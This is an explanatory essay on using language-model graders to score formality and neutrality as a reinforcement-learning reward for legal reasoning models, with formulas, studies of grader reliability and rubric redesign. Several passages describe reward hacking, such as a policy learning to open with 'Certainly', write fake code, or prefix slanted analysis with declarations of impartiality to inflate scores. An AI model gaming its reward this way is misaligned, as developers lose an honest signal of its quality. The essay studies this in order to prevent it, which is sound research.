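# Grading writing style with a language model as a training reward: reliability, bias and gaming

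## How a grader's style score trains another model

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers change how a large language model reasons and writes. The model being trained, called the policy, produces answers. Each answer receives a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. For arithmetic and programming, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known solution or by running the code against tests. Where no such check exists, developers can ask a second language model, called the grader, to score the policy's text using written criteria that describe what each score means. Much of the literature calls the grader an "LLM judge" or "verifier" and the criteria a "rubric".

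Writing style has no single correct answer. Two lawyers can explain the same ruling in entirely different sentences, both formal and neutral, so a program that compared texts with a reference answer would penalise good writing for its choice of words. Fixed rules also handle tone poorly, so *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score the style of a legal reasoning model's answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), who developed the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, had also named writing as a task for which dependable rewards are hard to build. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, they warned that a reward from a model, unlike one from fixed rules, becomes easier to exploit as training goes on.

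### From evaluating models to rewarding them

Researchers first used language-model graders to evaluate finished models. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to judge chatbots' answers to open-ended questions. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The graders of 2023 are now several generations old, and even for newer graders, agreement on finished answers is weak evidence of how reliable a score remains once a model trains on it.

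*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the use of written criteria in training to Constitutional AI in 2022, in which a list of plain-language principles guides a model's feedback on answers, and to Rule Based Rewards in 2024, which turned plain-language rules directly into rewards for safe behaviour. Guo and colleagues were still cautious in 2025, keeping to fixed rules for reasoning tasks and using rewards from a preference model only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in their second stage of reinforcement learning.

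By 2026 researchers were training models against written criteria in medicine, science and instruction following, and the grading had become cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes an evaluation framework whose scores also serve as a training reward. Grading 50 training steps on a set of instruction-following prompts cost about 12 dollars. Although no program can verify such a reward, people can read it criterion by criterion.

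### What a grader receives and returns

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out a typical arrangement. The grader receives the prompt, the policy's answer and a list of criteria, each with a weight. A positive weight marks something the answer should have, a negative weight something it should avoid. For each criterion *k* the grader returns a verdict *g*, which is 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it does not, and a fixed formula turns the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

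$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose the criteria for a legal memo are formal register (weight 2), neutral wording (weight 2) and emotional language (weight −1). A formal memo with biased wording and no emotional language scores (2 + 0 + 1)/5 = 0.6. Grading on a three-level scale is simpler. The grader reads one description for each of the scores 0, 0.5 and 1, and returns the score whose description best fits the whole text.

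Many graders write a short explanation along with the score, but only the score counts toward the reward. People can use the explanation to check the grading, as Mahmoud and colleagues did when they sorted grading errors by type.

A style grader has no reference answer, so it has to judge formality and neutrality from its criteria alone. Grading without a reference is much less reliable, at least in mathematics. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 passed wrong answers in 14 of 20 cases without a reference solution and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included one.

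### Scoring one text or comparing two

A grader can score one text at a time, or compare two texts and name the better one. Zheng and colleagues described the trade-off in 2023. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, so 16 answers take 16 single gradings but 120 comparisons. Single scores can miss small differences, and they are likely to shift more than comparisons do when someone replaces the grader with another model. The legal style grader scores single texts, while many published findings about graders concern pairs.

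Those findings do not transfer easily, because the same grader can behave differently in the two settings. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chat answers both ways. GPT-5 tied 59.8% of the pairs when it scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, but only 3.9% when it compared the two answers directly. When the separate scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore often tell which answer was better, but its separate scores were too coarse to show it. A three-level scale leaves even less room to record such differences.

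A grader can also pick a winner between two answers that it scores almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored paired answers separately, with average gaps of only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. When asked to choose, the same models still named winners, and on many questions the winner changed from one repetition to the next. Irrelevant features also seem to affect comparisons more than separate scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant features that graders tend to reward, which flipped about 35% of paired preferences but only 9% of judgements from absolute scores. Comparing pairs also introduces a bias towards whichever answer comes first, which cannot occur when each answer is graded alone.

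*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) reports no significant overall difference between scoring replies to hate speech one at a time and comparing them. This is partly because many of the models gave every reply the same score when grading one at a time. When a model did vary its scores, single grading could do better. One version of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.353 on coherence with single scores and 0.245 with comparisons.

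None of these studies graded formality or neutrality, and they disagree on which setting is safer. An error found in paired grading is a reason to test a single-text style grader for the same error, but the rate measured in paired grading can't be used to estimate how often the single-text grader will make it.

### One training step

Hu and colleagues trained their legal model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek that compares several answers to the same prompt with one another. Each step begins with sampling: the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. Guo and colleagues used 16 answers per question and 32 questions per step, which makes 512 texts. The grader then scores every text. Next, the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the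 rewards spread. The result is the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *rᵢ* is the reward of answer *i*, and *G* is the number of answers in the group. The last operation, the update, makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Advantages further from zero cause larger changes. The method caps how much any one update can gain from shifting an answer's probability, and it adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Then the cycle starts again with fresh answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model that Guo and colleagues trained this way, went through 10,400 such steps.

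If four answers to the same prompt get style scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.217. The formula then gives the first answer an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. Scores of 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 produce the same advantages, so training now encourages an answer that scored 0.5, a score it discouraged in the first group. The effect of a score on the policy therefore depends on how the other answers to the same prompt scored.

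If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group gives no learning signal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty rewards, points out that such groups are common even when the grading is correct. When the scores in a group differ only slightly, dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the differences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as one of the method's built-in biases, which gives larger advantages on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. In a group of 16 where 15 answers score 0.5 and one scores 1, the top answer gets an advantage of about 3.9, the highest possible in a group of that size, even if the grader scored it wrongly.

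Subtracting the mean also makes the grader's accuracy among answers to the same prompt matter more than its accuracy across prompts. Landesberg found a correlation of 0.47 between GPT-5's scores and the reference labels across all chat answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the apparent agreement came from prompts where all the answers were good or all were poor, and GRPO removes those differences between prompts. Landesberg studied the selection of finished answers and did not train a model, so applying the result to training is an inference, though it follows closely from the formula.

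The update applies one advantage to the whole answer, so it does not identify which sentence lowered the score. The policy's writing changes only because, over thousands of groups, some features appear more often in higher-scoring answers. Those features may not be the ones the criteria describe.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, whose controlled experiments rest on this idea, write a grader's score as a sum of three parts:

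$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

True quality is what the score should measure, which here is how formal and neutral the text is. Bias is the part of the score that depends on other features of the text, such as extra credit for length or a stock phrase. Noise is the part that doesn't depend on the text, as when the same paragraph gets 0.5 on one grading and 1 on the next. Wang and colleagues stress that nobody can observe true quality directly. A person or a stronger grader can only supply another score, with its own bias and noise.

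On a three-level scale the sum is a simplification, since a text that deserves a 1 can only be scored too low, never too high. It still helps show which parts of the score affect the policy. A grader that is equally harsh on every text lowers every score in the group by the same amount, so subtracting the group mean removes the harshness. Bias affects the policy only when it differs between answers to the same prompt.

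Noise in the grader raises the scores of good and bad answers about equally often, so its effects largely cancel over many groups. This leaves a weaker version of the right signal, and the policy learns more slowly. Bias favours the same feature every time, so its effects add up and the policy learns to produce that feature rather than better writing.

When a grader only accepts or rejects, random errors slow training by multiplying the learning signal by one minus the rate of wrong acceptances minus the rate of wrong rejections. If the grader wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones, the multiplier is 0.7. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation adds a further factor. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that training moves in the right direction when the multiplier is above zero, drifts when it is zero and reverses when it is below zero. Gupta and Joshi cite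 a case from mathematics in which a model scored 72.0% on a test after training with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards.

However, another model in the same study collapsed at 30% noise. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that when the penalty for drifting from the reference model stays fixed, a weaker signal also lowers the level of performance at which training settles, so training for longer may not make up the loss.

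The steering effect is easiest to see where true quality is known. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic, deliberately adding errors to an exact checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word, and its accuracy stalled below the normal level. When the accepted word was "python", the model began to write imitation program code with made-up results, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict which outcome followed. The sizes of these effects should not be applied to legal prose, which is very different from arithmetic, but the mechanism should carry over because GRPO handles a reward the same way whatever it measures.

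Reward hacking is the name for the bad case. Wang and colleagues define it as training in which the average bias in the scores rises while average true quality stays level or falls:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{bias}] > 0 \quad\text{while}\quad \frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{true quality}] \le 0$$

A policy meets the definition if its style score rises because every answer now opens with a declaration of impartiality, while the analysis that follows is as slanted as before. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because GRPO reinforces whatever earns a higher score. The definition is rather strict, since it excludes a run in which the writing improves slightly while the bias grows fast, even though the final score would be nearly as misleading.

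The bias can also come from the grading criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues separate cases where the grader misapplies the criteria from cases where the criteria leave out something important. In their experiments on medical and scientific questions, a stronger grader misapplied the criteria much less often. But strong graders preferred the trained model's answers when they used the criteria, and preferred the answers from before training when they did not.

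## Writing the criteria for formality and neutrality on three levels

The legal style grader works from three short descriptions, so it is easy to check what they cover. Hu and colleagues used Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, a Google model from November 2025, as the grader. It gives each response one of three scores:

- 1 if the response is formal, neutral and objective
- 0.5 if it is generally so, with only minor subjective or emotional expressions
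- 0 if it is informal or contains substantial subjective or emotional language

Hu and colleagues doubted that rules alone could assess these qualities reliably, and with good reason. Rules work from words or patterns, while style often depends on how the words combine. *Inter-rater Agreement on Sentence Formality* (Lahiri and Lu, 2011) gives the example "For all the stars in the sky, I do not care", in which each word can pass as formal but the whole sentence does not. Neutrality also depends on context, since "cruel" can be an insult in one sentence and a legal finding in another.

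In Hu and colleagues' formula, the style score depends on the response and the grading prompt, but not on the legal question. The response consists of a reasoning trace, in which the model works through the case, and a final answer. Together these averaged about 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data for statutory law, so a single number describes the style of a long document. Hu and colleagues published the three descriptions but not the full prompt, which may define the terms further. What follows therefore tests only the descriptions, and the grader may do better.

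### Grading four invented extracts

Suppose a tenant's heating breaks down. The tenant reports it on 4 and 19 January, the landlord arranges a repair on 2 March, and the tenant withholds three months' rent. The landlord sues for the full amount. Here are four extracts from possible answers, each with the score the descriptions support.

| Extract | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional aside | The tenant reported the defect on 4 and 19 January and withheld rent for three months. The landlord, most regrettably, did not arrange a repair until 2 March. The court must decide what reduction in rent the defect justified. | 0.5 |
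| One contraction | The tenant reported the defect on 4 and 19 January and withheld rent for three months. The landlord didn't arrange a repair until 2 March. The court must decide what reduction in rent the defect justified. | Unclear |
| Slanted | The tenant did not pay rent for three consecutive months. The lease required payment on the first day of each month. The landlord arranged and paid for a repair on 2 March. The claim for the full amount is well founded. | Probably 1 |
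| Casual | So the tenant didn't pay three months' rent, and the landlord left the heating broken for about two. They've both got paperwork to back that up. The court's got to work out what a cold flat was worth. | 0 |

Only the extract with the emotional aside gets a sensible score without guesswork. The extract with one contraction fits none of the levels. A strict grader would not give it a 1 because it isn't quite formal. The description of 0.5 allows for subjective or emotional expressions, but the extract has none. A score of 0 would penalize "didn't" as heavily as a rant. The grader has to guess, and if its guesses vary, the gap in the criteria adds noise to the score.

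The slanted extract leaves out both of the tenant's reports, which make up the whole defence, but its wording is formal and unemotional. A grader given only the response can't detect the omission unless another part of the response mentions it. Even a grader given the full case file would have trouble penalising the omission, because the descriptions of 0.5 and 0 cover subjective and emotional language, and this extract contains neither.

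The casual extract is fair to both sides, yet it gets the same score as an angry and partisan one. If these four extracts were a group of answers to the same prompt, and the grader gave the one with the contraction 0.5, GRPO's formula would give the slanted extract an advantage of +1.41, the casual one −1.41 and the other two zero, so training would encourage only the slanted answer.

"Minor" and "substantial" also leave a wide gap between them, and neither is tied to the length of the response. Two emotional sentences can be most of a short paragraph but are a tiny fraction of a 4,800-token response. Lahiri (2015), in *SQUINKY! A Corpus of Sentence-level Formality, Informativeness, and Implicature*, points out that sentences from the same document vary widely in formality, so any score for a whole document needs a rule for combining them.

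### What formality means

Linguists don't agree on a definition of formality. In *An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication*, Pavlick and Tetreault found that some researchers define it by the situation, for example by the social distance between the people involved, and others by features of the text, such as slang and poor grammar.

*Formality of language*, by Heylighen and Dewaele, defines formality more exactly. An expression is formal when it is precise and its meaning does not depend on context. Context is everything outside the expression that a reader needs to interpret it unambiguously (Heylighen and Dewaele, 2002, *Variation in the contextuality of language*). For example, "I'll see him tomorrow" becomes formal as "Karen Jones will see John Smith on October 13, 1999". Their prototype of formal language is the sentence that a judge reads out at the end of a trial,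 where no part of the verdict should be open to misinterpretation.

Heylighen and Dewaele call this deep formality and contrast it with surface formality, which is attention to form for the sake of convention. A legal answer full of "hereinafter" and "the aforementioned party" has surface formality even if readers can't tell which party owes what. They also describe a politician who adopts a formal style to seem precise and objective while hiding the details of a policy. A formal manner can therefore make a text look more objective than it is, which is a strong reason to score formality and objectivity separately.

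To serve as a criterion, a definition needs signs that a grader can look for. Pavlick and Tetreault had people rewrite 1,000 informal sentences from Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site, to make them more formal, and examined 100 of the rewrites. Half changed the capitalisation and 39% changed the punctuation. A third replaced a phrase with a more formal one, 19% removed filler words, 16% expanded contractions, and 16% added information that the original had left to context.

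Some of these signs matter little for a legal model, which seldom omits a capital letter. Most of Hu and colleagues' training cases are also in Chinese, which has no capital letters or contractions like "didn't". Conversational phrasing and unclear references are more useful signs here. An unclear reference is a failure of deep formality that could not be found by checking for slang words.

### Neutral wording and balanced content

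Wikipedia's editors have had a written policy on neutrality since February 2001, according to *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (Risker, 2026). In June 2026 a working group proposed a short version for all language editions. Under this version, articles should be impartial and objective and reflect the range of knowledge in reliable published sources. Risker notes that the English policy already contains all of this and expands on it considerably.

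The English policy applies to both the wording and the content of an article. For wording, editors should avoid judgemental language, attribute opinions to the people who hold them, and state uncontested facts plainly. Writing "claimed" instead of "said", for example, casts doubt on the speaker. For content, editors should include every significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. An article can follow all the wording rules and still fail on content because of the facts it selects, as the slanted extract about the rent does.

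The policy warns editors against presenting a fringe view as the equal of an established one, so balance in this sense does not require giving both sides equal space. Nor does it in law, where a court has to decide and a one-sided result can be correct. A balanced legal answer sets out each party's material arguments and evidence, then gives reasons for its conclusion. It is judged against the case record and the applicable law rather than the published sources on a topic.

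The criterion for neutral wording needs a similar adjustment. If a statute makes cruelty an aggravating factor, the answer has to discuss whether an act was cruel. "The prosecution argues that the method was cruel, citing the medical report" and "This cruel and disgusting act" both contain the word, but only the first is neutral.

The third term in the legal criteria, "objective", seems redundant. The proposed Wikipedia standard pairs it with "impartial" and doesn't distinguish the two. Its most useful meaning for a grader is probably that the text doesn't present opinions as facts, which a rule about attributing opinions already covers.

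### How far people agree

If people disagree about which texts are formal, a grader has no firm standard to match. Lahiri and Lu asked two native English-speaking undergraduates to rate 500 sentences from 1 (very informal) to 5 (very formal). Lahiri later collected ratings from 1 to 7 for 7,032 sentences in two rounds of crowdsourcing, with five raters per sentence in each round. Pavlick and Tetreault reused the news and blog sentences from that collection and added emails and posts from Yahoo Answers. Each figure below would be 1 if raters agreed perfectly, but the columns use different statistics, so only their patterns are comparable.

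| Kind of text | Lahiri and Lu: two raters, corrected for chance | Lahiri: correlation between rounds | Pavlick and Tetreault: reliability of five raters' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | – | – | 0.83 |
| Forums and question sites | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Blogs | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| News | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Academic papers | 0.08 | – | – |
| All kinds together | 0.58 | 0.68 | – |

In the two columns with a combined figure, agreement is higher across all kinds of text than within any one kind. People can easily tell a forum post from a newspaper report, but they have much more trouble ranking sentences from the same newspaper. The two raters agreed hardly more than chance on academic papers, which are probably the closest to legal answers. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, and these are likely to be about equally formal, so the style reward depends on the distinctions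 people make least consistently.

These figures may be too pessimistic for a grader with written criteria. The researchers gave their raters little or no guidance on formality because they wanted to study people's intuitions. The raters also saw only single sentences, and some of those from academic papers were fragments or two sentences run together. The two undergraduates also differed in severity, with one rating many sentences as formal and the other rating nearly as many as informal. A clear description of each level could reduce such differences.

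*Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) reports a similar pattern for sentences rewritten to change their formality. Annotators agreed most on whether a rewrite kept the content, less on its fluency and least on its style.

The evidence for neutrality is less direct. In *Seeing Like an AI* (2024), GPT-4 rewrote Wikipedia edits that had broken the neutrality policy, and crowdworkers preferred its versions to those of Wikipedia's own editors. GPT-4 also made many grammatical and stylistic changes, which may have influenced the crowdworkers. This suggests that people without training in the policy can mistake good writing for neutral writing. The models tested in the paper largely failed to detect violations of the policy, but they are too old for this result to count against a current grader.

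Emotional wording is probably the easiest part of neutrality to agree on. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had people rate 600 sentences for sentiment and another 600 for toxicity. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity, which the researchers consider more subjective. Neither is the same as neutrality, because a positive sentence can be neutral, as when a court finds that a defendant cooperated fully. These studies give no comparable figure for balance, which a rater could not judge from a single sentence.

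People rating the same texts can be much more reliable on one quality than on another. Lahiri also asked for ratings of implicature, meaning how much a sentence leaves unsaid. The correlation between rounds was 0.14 for implicature, compared with 0.68 for formality. If the raters had given one score for both, it would have hidden how unreliable the implicature ratings were.

### Separate scores with anchor examples

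The legal criteria could be rewritten as three scores, for formality, neutral wording and balanced content. In the version below, a "slip" is a contraction, a conversational phrase or an unclear reference, and a "lapse" is a loaded or emotional expression, or a party's disputed claim stated as fact.

| Score | Formality | Neutral wording | Balanced content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No slips | No lapses | Covers the material facts and arguments of both sides and gives reasons for any conclusion |
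| 0.5 | Isolated slips, at most about one per page | Isolated lapses, at most about one per page | Covers both sides' main arguments but omits a lesser material point or the reasons for a conclusion |
| 0 | More frequent slips | More frequent lapses | Omits the main argument of one side |

The limit of one per page is arbitrary, and developers would have to adjust it after trying it on real answers. But it lets two people who disagree about a score find out why. The rent extracts now get different combinations of scores. The extract with the emotional aside loses half a point for wording, and the one with the contraction loses half a point for formality. The slanted extract gets 0 for balance and the casual one gets 0 for formality, with full marks for everything else.

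Anchor examples are sample texts that show the grader what each score looks like. They work best when only one quality changes at a time. For neutral wording the three anchors could be:

- 1: "The landlord did not arrange a repair until 2 March."
- 0.5: "The landlord, most regrettably, did not arrange a repair until 2 March." (in a page that is otherwise neutral)
- 0: "The heartless landlord shamefully abandoned the tenant until 2 March."

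All three neutrality anchors are formal, so the grader can't learn from them to mark down casual writing for neutrality. Likewise, the formality anchors should all be neutral. The anchor for a 0 could be "So yeah, the landlord got the heating sorted on 2 March", which is informal but takes nobody's side.

The middle level needs the most care. Pavlick and Tetreault found that two kinds of sentence averaged near the middle of their formality scale. Raters agreed that "You should try herbal peppermint tea" was neither formal nor informal, but they disagreed sharply about a sentence that addressed a governor by title and then wished someone in hell, because it mixed formal and informal elements. On a three-level scale, both could get 0.5. The rewritten criteria use 0.5 only for a formal text with isolated slips, and an anchor example should show such a text.

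Vaugrante and Hagendorff chose their anchors sensibly, taking sentences on which their human raters largely agreed and whose average rating was close to a point on the scale. Using ten recent models as graders, they then compared short prompts with long ones that described the scores in detail and included examples. For toxicity, the long prompts reduced the average distance between the graders' overall mean and the human mean from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. For sentiment, they made almost no difference.

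The improvement can't be credited to anchors alone, because the longest prompts also contained scoring principles and a step-by-step reasoning procedure. Part of the gain came from a scale from −3 to 3, on which graders with short prompts overestimated how toxic sentences were, perhaps because they interpreted zero as "neutral" and not as a midpoint. Still, the result suggests that detailed criteria help most with qualities people disagree about, and formality in legal prose seems to be one.

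*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) also found that more detailed instructions tend to make a grader's scores steadier when the wording of the prompt changes. But Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite earlier research in which long or complex prompts made graders less accurate, so new criteria need to be checked against human scores before training.

Separate scores require more computation and more input. With one grader call per quality, the 512 texts in each training step of DeepSeek-R1 would need 1,536 gradings. Asking for all three scores in one call takes less computation, but the score for one quality may then influence the others. Single-sentence anchors add little to a prompt that already contains a 4,800-token response. Full-length anchors would show how often a slip may occur, but the first one alone could double the prompt's length. The score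 for balance also requires the case file, which the legal style grader does not receive.

Experts also need time to write the criteria. For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one expert draft each set of criteria for grading research reports, a second review it and a third make final changes. They report more than 2,800 hours of work for 2,593 criteria, or a little over an hour each, including the time spent writing the research tasks. Each set applied to a single task. Style criteria apply to every answer, so developers would need to write them only once per language and type of document.

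Finally, developers have to decide how to combine the scores. A plain average gives the slanted extract and the casual extract 0.67 each, although for a legal model the slant is surely the worse fault. They could give balance more weight, or treat it as part of the legal task and leave it out of the style reward. If they leave it out, they need to check it elsewhere, because a slanted answer could satisfy all of Hu and colleagues' other auxiliary rewards, which cover output format, citations and whether the cited statutes support the conclusion.

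### How many levels

Three levels may still be too few for each quality. In the most direct study of scales, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks, whose tasks ranged from judging whether two sentences mean the same to rating summaries and chat answers. The study compared each item's average human score with its average model score, using the intraclass correlation. This reaches 1 only when the scores match exactly, so it falls if one side is consistently harsher.

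Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. It varied far more between tasks. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.905 for sentence similarity and 0.862 for toxicity, but 0.582 for summaries and 0.517 for chat answers. On the last two, the human panel was consistent but the models disagreed with one another. For chat answers, 0–10 was the best of the three scales. In style grading, spotting emotional language resembles rating toxicity, while judging the register of a whole answer is more like rating a summary.

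This study gives little guidance on whether to use three levels. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, such as 3.5 out of 5, so the experiment tested the range of the numbers more than the number of levels. The models were also a generation or more behind the legal grader and answered without a reasoning step.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested newer reasoning models and got a somewhat different result. Scales of 0–100 and of 0–1 with two decimals did slightly better than seven-point scales. After conversion to a 1–7 range, the average error per sentence was 0.44 points (7% of the range) on the finer scales and 0.55 points (9%) on the coarser ones.

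Those percentages can be roughly compared with the rounding error of a three-level scale. Suppose the true quality of texts is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a perfect grader rounds each one to 0, 0.5 or 1. The average rounding error is 0.125, or 12.5% of the range, which is more than the actual graders' total error on sentiment and toxicity. With five levels it would be 6.25%. If good graders can judge style as precisely as they judge sentiment, a three-level scale loses some of that precision. The calculation would change if most texts clustered at one level, as legal answers may well do.

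Studies with few levels point in different directions:

- Sharma and colleagues compared two and three levels for grading research reports. Agreement with people, measured by a score called macro F1 that averages accuracy over the labels, was about 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three.
- *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) used 0, 0.5 and 1 to grade how AI agents call software tools, and recommends keeping the three levels. When the researchers converted every 0.5 into a pass or fail, the ranking of the graders changed almost completely.
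- *PersistBench* (2026) tried scales of five to ten points on 30 samples with three graders. All three gave the same score 40% of the time with five points and 13% with ten.
- *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* found that a five-point scale modestly improved reliability for qualities such as the naturalness of a chat reply, and that seven points brought no consistent further gain.

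The drop that Sharma and colleagues found is partly due to chance, because random guesses match less often when there are more levels. With equally common labels, guessing would score 0.5 on two levels and 0.33 on three. The graders got about half of the way from guessing to perfect agreement with two levels and a third of the way with three, so the middle level did cause some real disagreement. Exact agreement is also harder on a ten-point scale than on a five-point one for the same reason.

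*AgentJudgeBench* supports three levels less strongly than it appears to, because it never asked graders to choose between two. It converted their scores instead and counted every 0.5 as correct, which favored the graders that hedged most. The finding does suggest that graders used the middle score to express uncertainty about a verdict. In a style reward, 0.5 should mean that the text has isolated slips. If a grader also gives 0.5 when it can't decide, the score will mix those texts with doubtful cases, so the criteria should tell the grader to choose the closest description even when it is unsure.

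Human raters seem to agree more about formality when they have more than two levels to choose from. In earlier work where raters chose between formal and informal, chance-corrected agreement was 0.164 for blogs and 0.019 for news. With five levels, Lahiri and Lu obtained 0.172 and 0.161 on the same statistic. Formality varies by degrees, and people forced to choose between two levels draw the line in different places.

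Five levels per quality are therefore worth testing against three, on the same legal answers and with the same human raters. The change would require six more descriptions for the three qualities, each with anchors that people can agree on. The figure of 0.08 for academic prose suggests that such anchors may be hard to find. Scoring each quality separately on three levels recovers some of the lost detail without the extra descriptions. The unweighted average of the three scores can take seven values, and when it falls, developers can see which quality caused the drop.

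## Choosing the scorer: counting rules, trained classifiers or a prompted model

A prompted language model is one way to score style. A program can also count features of a text, such as legal terms or sentence length, and calculate a score from them. A classifier, usually a smaller model trained on labelled examples, can estimate how likely the text is to be formal or neutral. Two groups working on Chinese legal models made opposite choices in autumn 2026. Hu and colleagues used rules to check an answer's format and a grader to score its style. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used rules for style and a grader to check whether an answer covers the relevant people, facts and statutes.

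Cai and colleagues argue that a grader is necessary only when the score depends on the question. They consider style mainly a property of the text itself, so a program can score it and will give the same text the same score every time. Hu and colleagues' style score doesn't depend on the question either, but the two groups disagree about whether counting captures style well enough.

### Measuring distance from real judgments

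LexReward's style reward measures how closely an answer resembles an average Chinese court judgment, which is only an indirect measure of formality and neutrality. Cai and colleagues averaged five features across 1,000 real judgments, and a program compares each answer with those averages.

| Feature | Measurement in the answer | Target from real judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Legal terms | Each term's share of all legal terms | The same shares in the judgments |
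| Sentiment words | Each word's share of all sentiment words | The same shares in the judgments |
| Conjunctions | Share of all words | 1.91% |
| Sentence length | Mean and standard deviation, in characters | 64.7 and 45.3 |
| Word sequences | Share of three- to six-word sequences that also occur in at least ten judgments | The judgments' average shares |

For conjunctions, the distance is simply the difference between the two percentages. For sentence length and word sequences it is the straight-line distance, as between two points on a graph. For the first two features, the program looks up words in a dictionary of legal terms or sentiment words and compares their shares using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares match and grows as they differ:

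$$d(y) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q_y(t)}$$

Here *P(t)* is the share of term *t* in the judgments and *Q(t)* is its share in the answer *y*. A term missing from the answer is given a tiny share, so leaving out many common terms makes the score much worse.

The five distances have different units. The program therefore divides each distance *dₖ* by *sₖ*, its average over a separate set of texts from 986 judgments. It then averages the five results and adds a minus sign, so that closer answers score higher:

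$$R = -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{d_k(y)}{s_k}$$

Suppose an answer's sentences average 30 characters, with a standard deviation of 20. Its distance from the target is about 42.9, and dividing by the scale of 26.1 gives 1.65. If 3% of its words are conjunctions, the scaled distance for conjunctions is 0.94. If the other three scaled distances are 1, the reward is −(1.65 + 0.94 + 3)/5, or about −1.12. The 986 texts average −1 by construction, so this answer is slightly further from the norm than a typical judgment. A policy could score above −1 by writing prose closer to the average than most judges do.

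Cai and colleagues tested the rules on 1,000 pairs from the benchmark in *CLASE* (Ma, Ye and Xie, 2026). Each pair contains a passage from a real judgment and an imitation of it. To make the imitation, one model rewrote the passage in everyday language and another turned it back into legal prose. The rules scored the real passage higher in 79.0% of pairs, against 50% by chance. The two dictionary features alone reached 76.5% and the other three 77.5%, so using all five adds little. One general-purpose reward model, a network trained on pairs of texts to give the better one a higher score, reached 78.5% without calibration on judgments.

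Cai and colleagues also used the rules to train a reward model. They had five small models answer each question, scored the answers with the rules, and trained the reward model to prefer the higher-scoring ones. It reached 81.75%, slightly better than the rules. They suggest that a trained model can separate answers that the rules score equally. That can't explain much here, since the style score is continuous and ties should be rare. The reward model started from a language model, so it may have picked up features that the rules don't count.

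All of these figures come from tests of telling real judgments from imitations, a task that suits rules built to measure closeness to real ones. Under GRPO, the scorer has to rank several imitations written by the same policy, which is probably harder.

The rules have a more serious gap in measuring neutrality. The sentiment feature compares the mix of sentiment words, not their number. Two answers with the same sentiment words in the same proportions get the same score, even if one contains ten times as many. An answer can therefore become much more emotional without moving away from the target.

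### Style checks written as code

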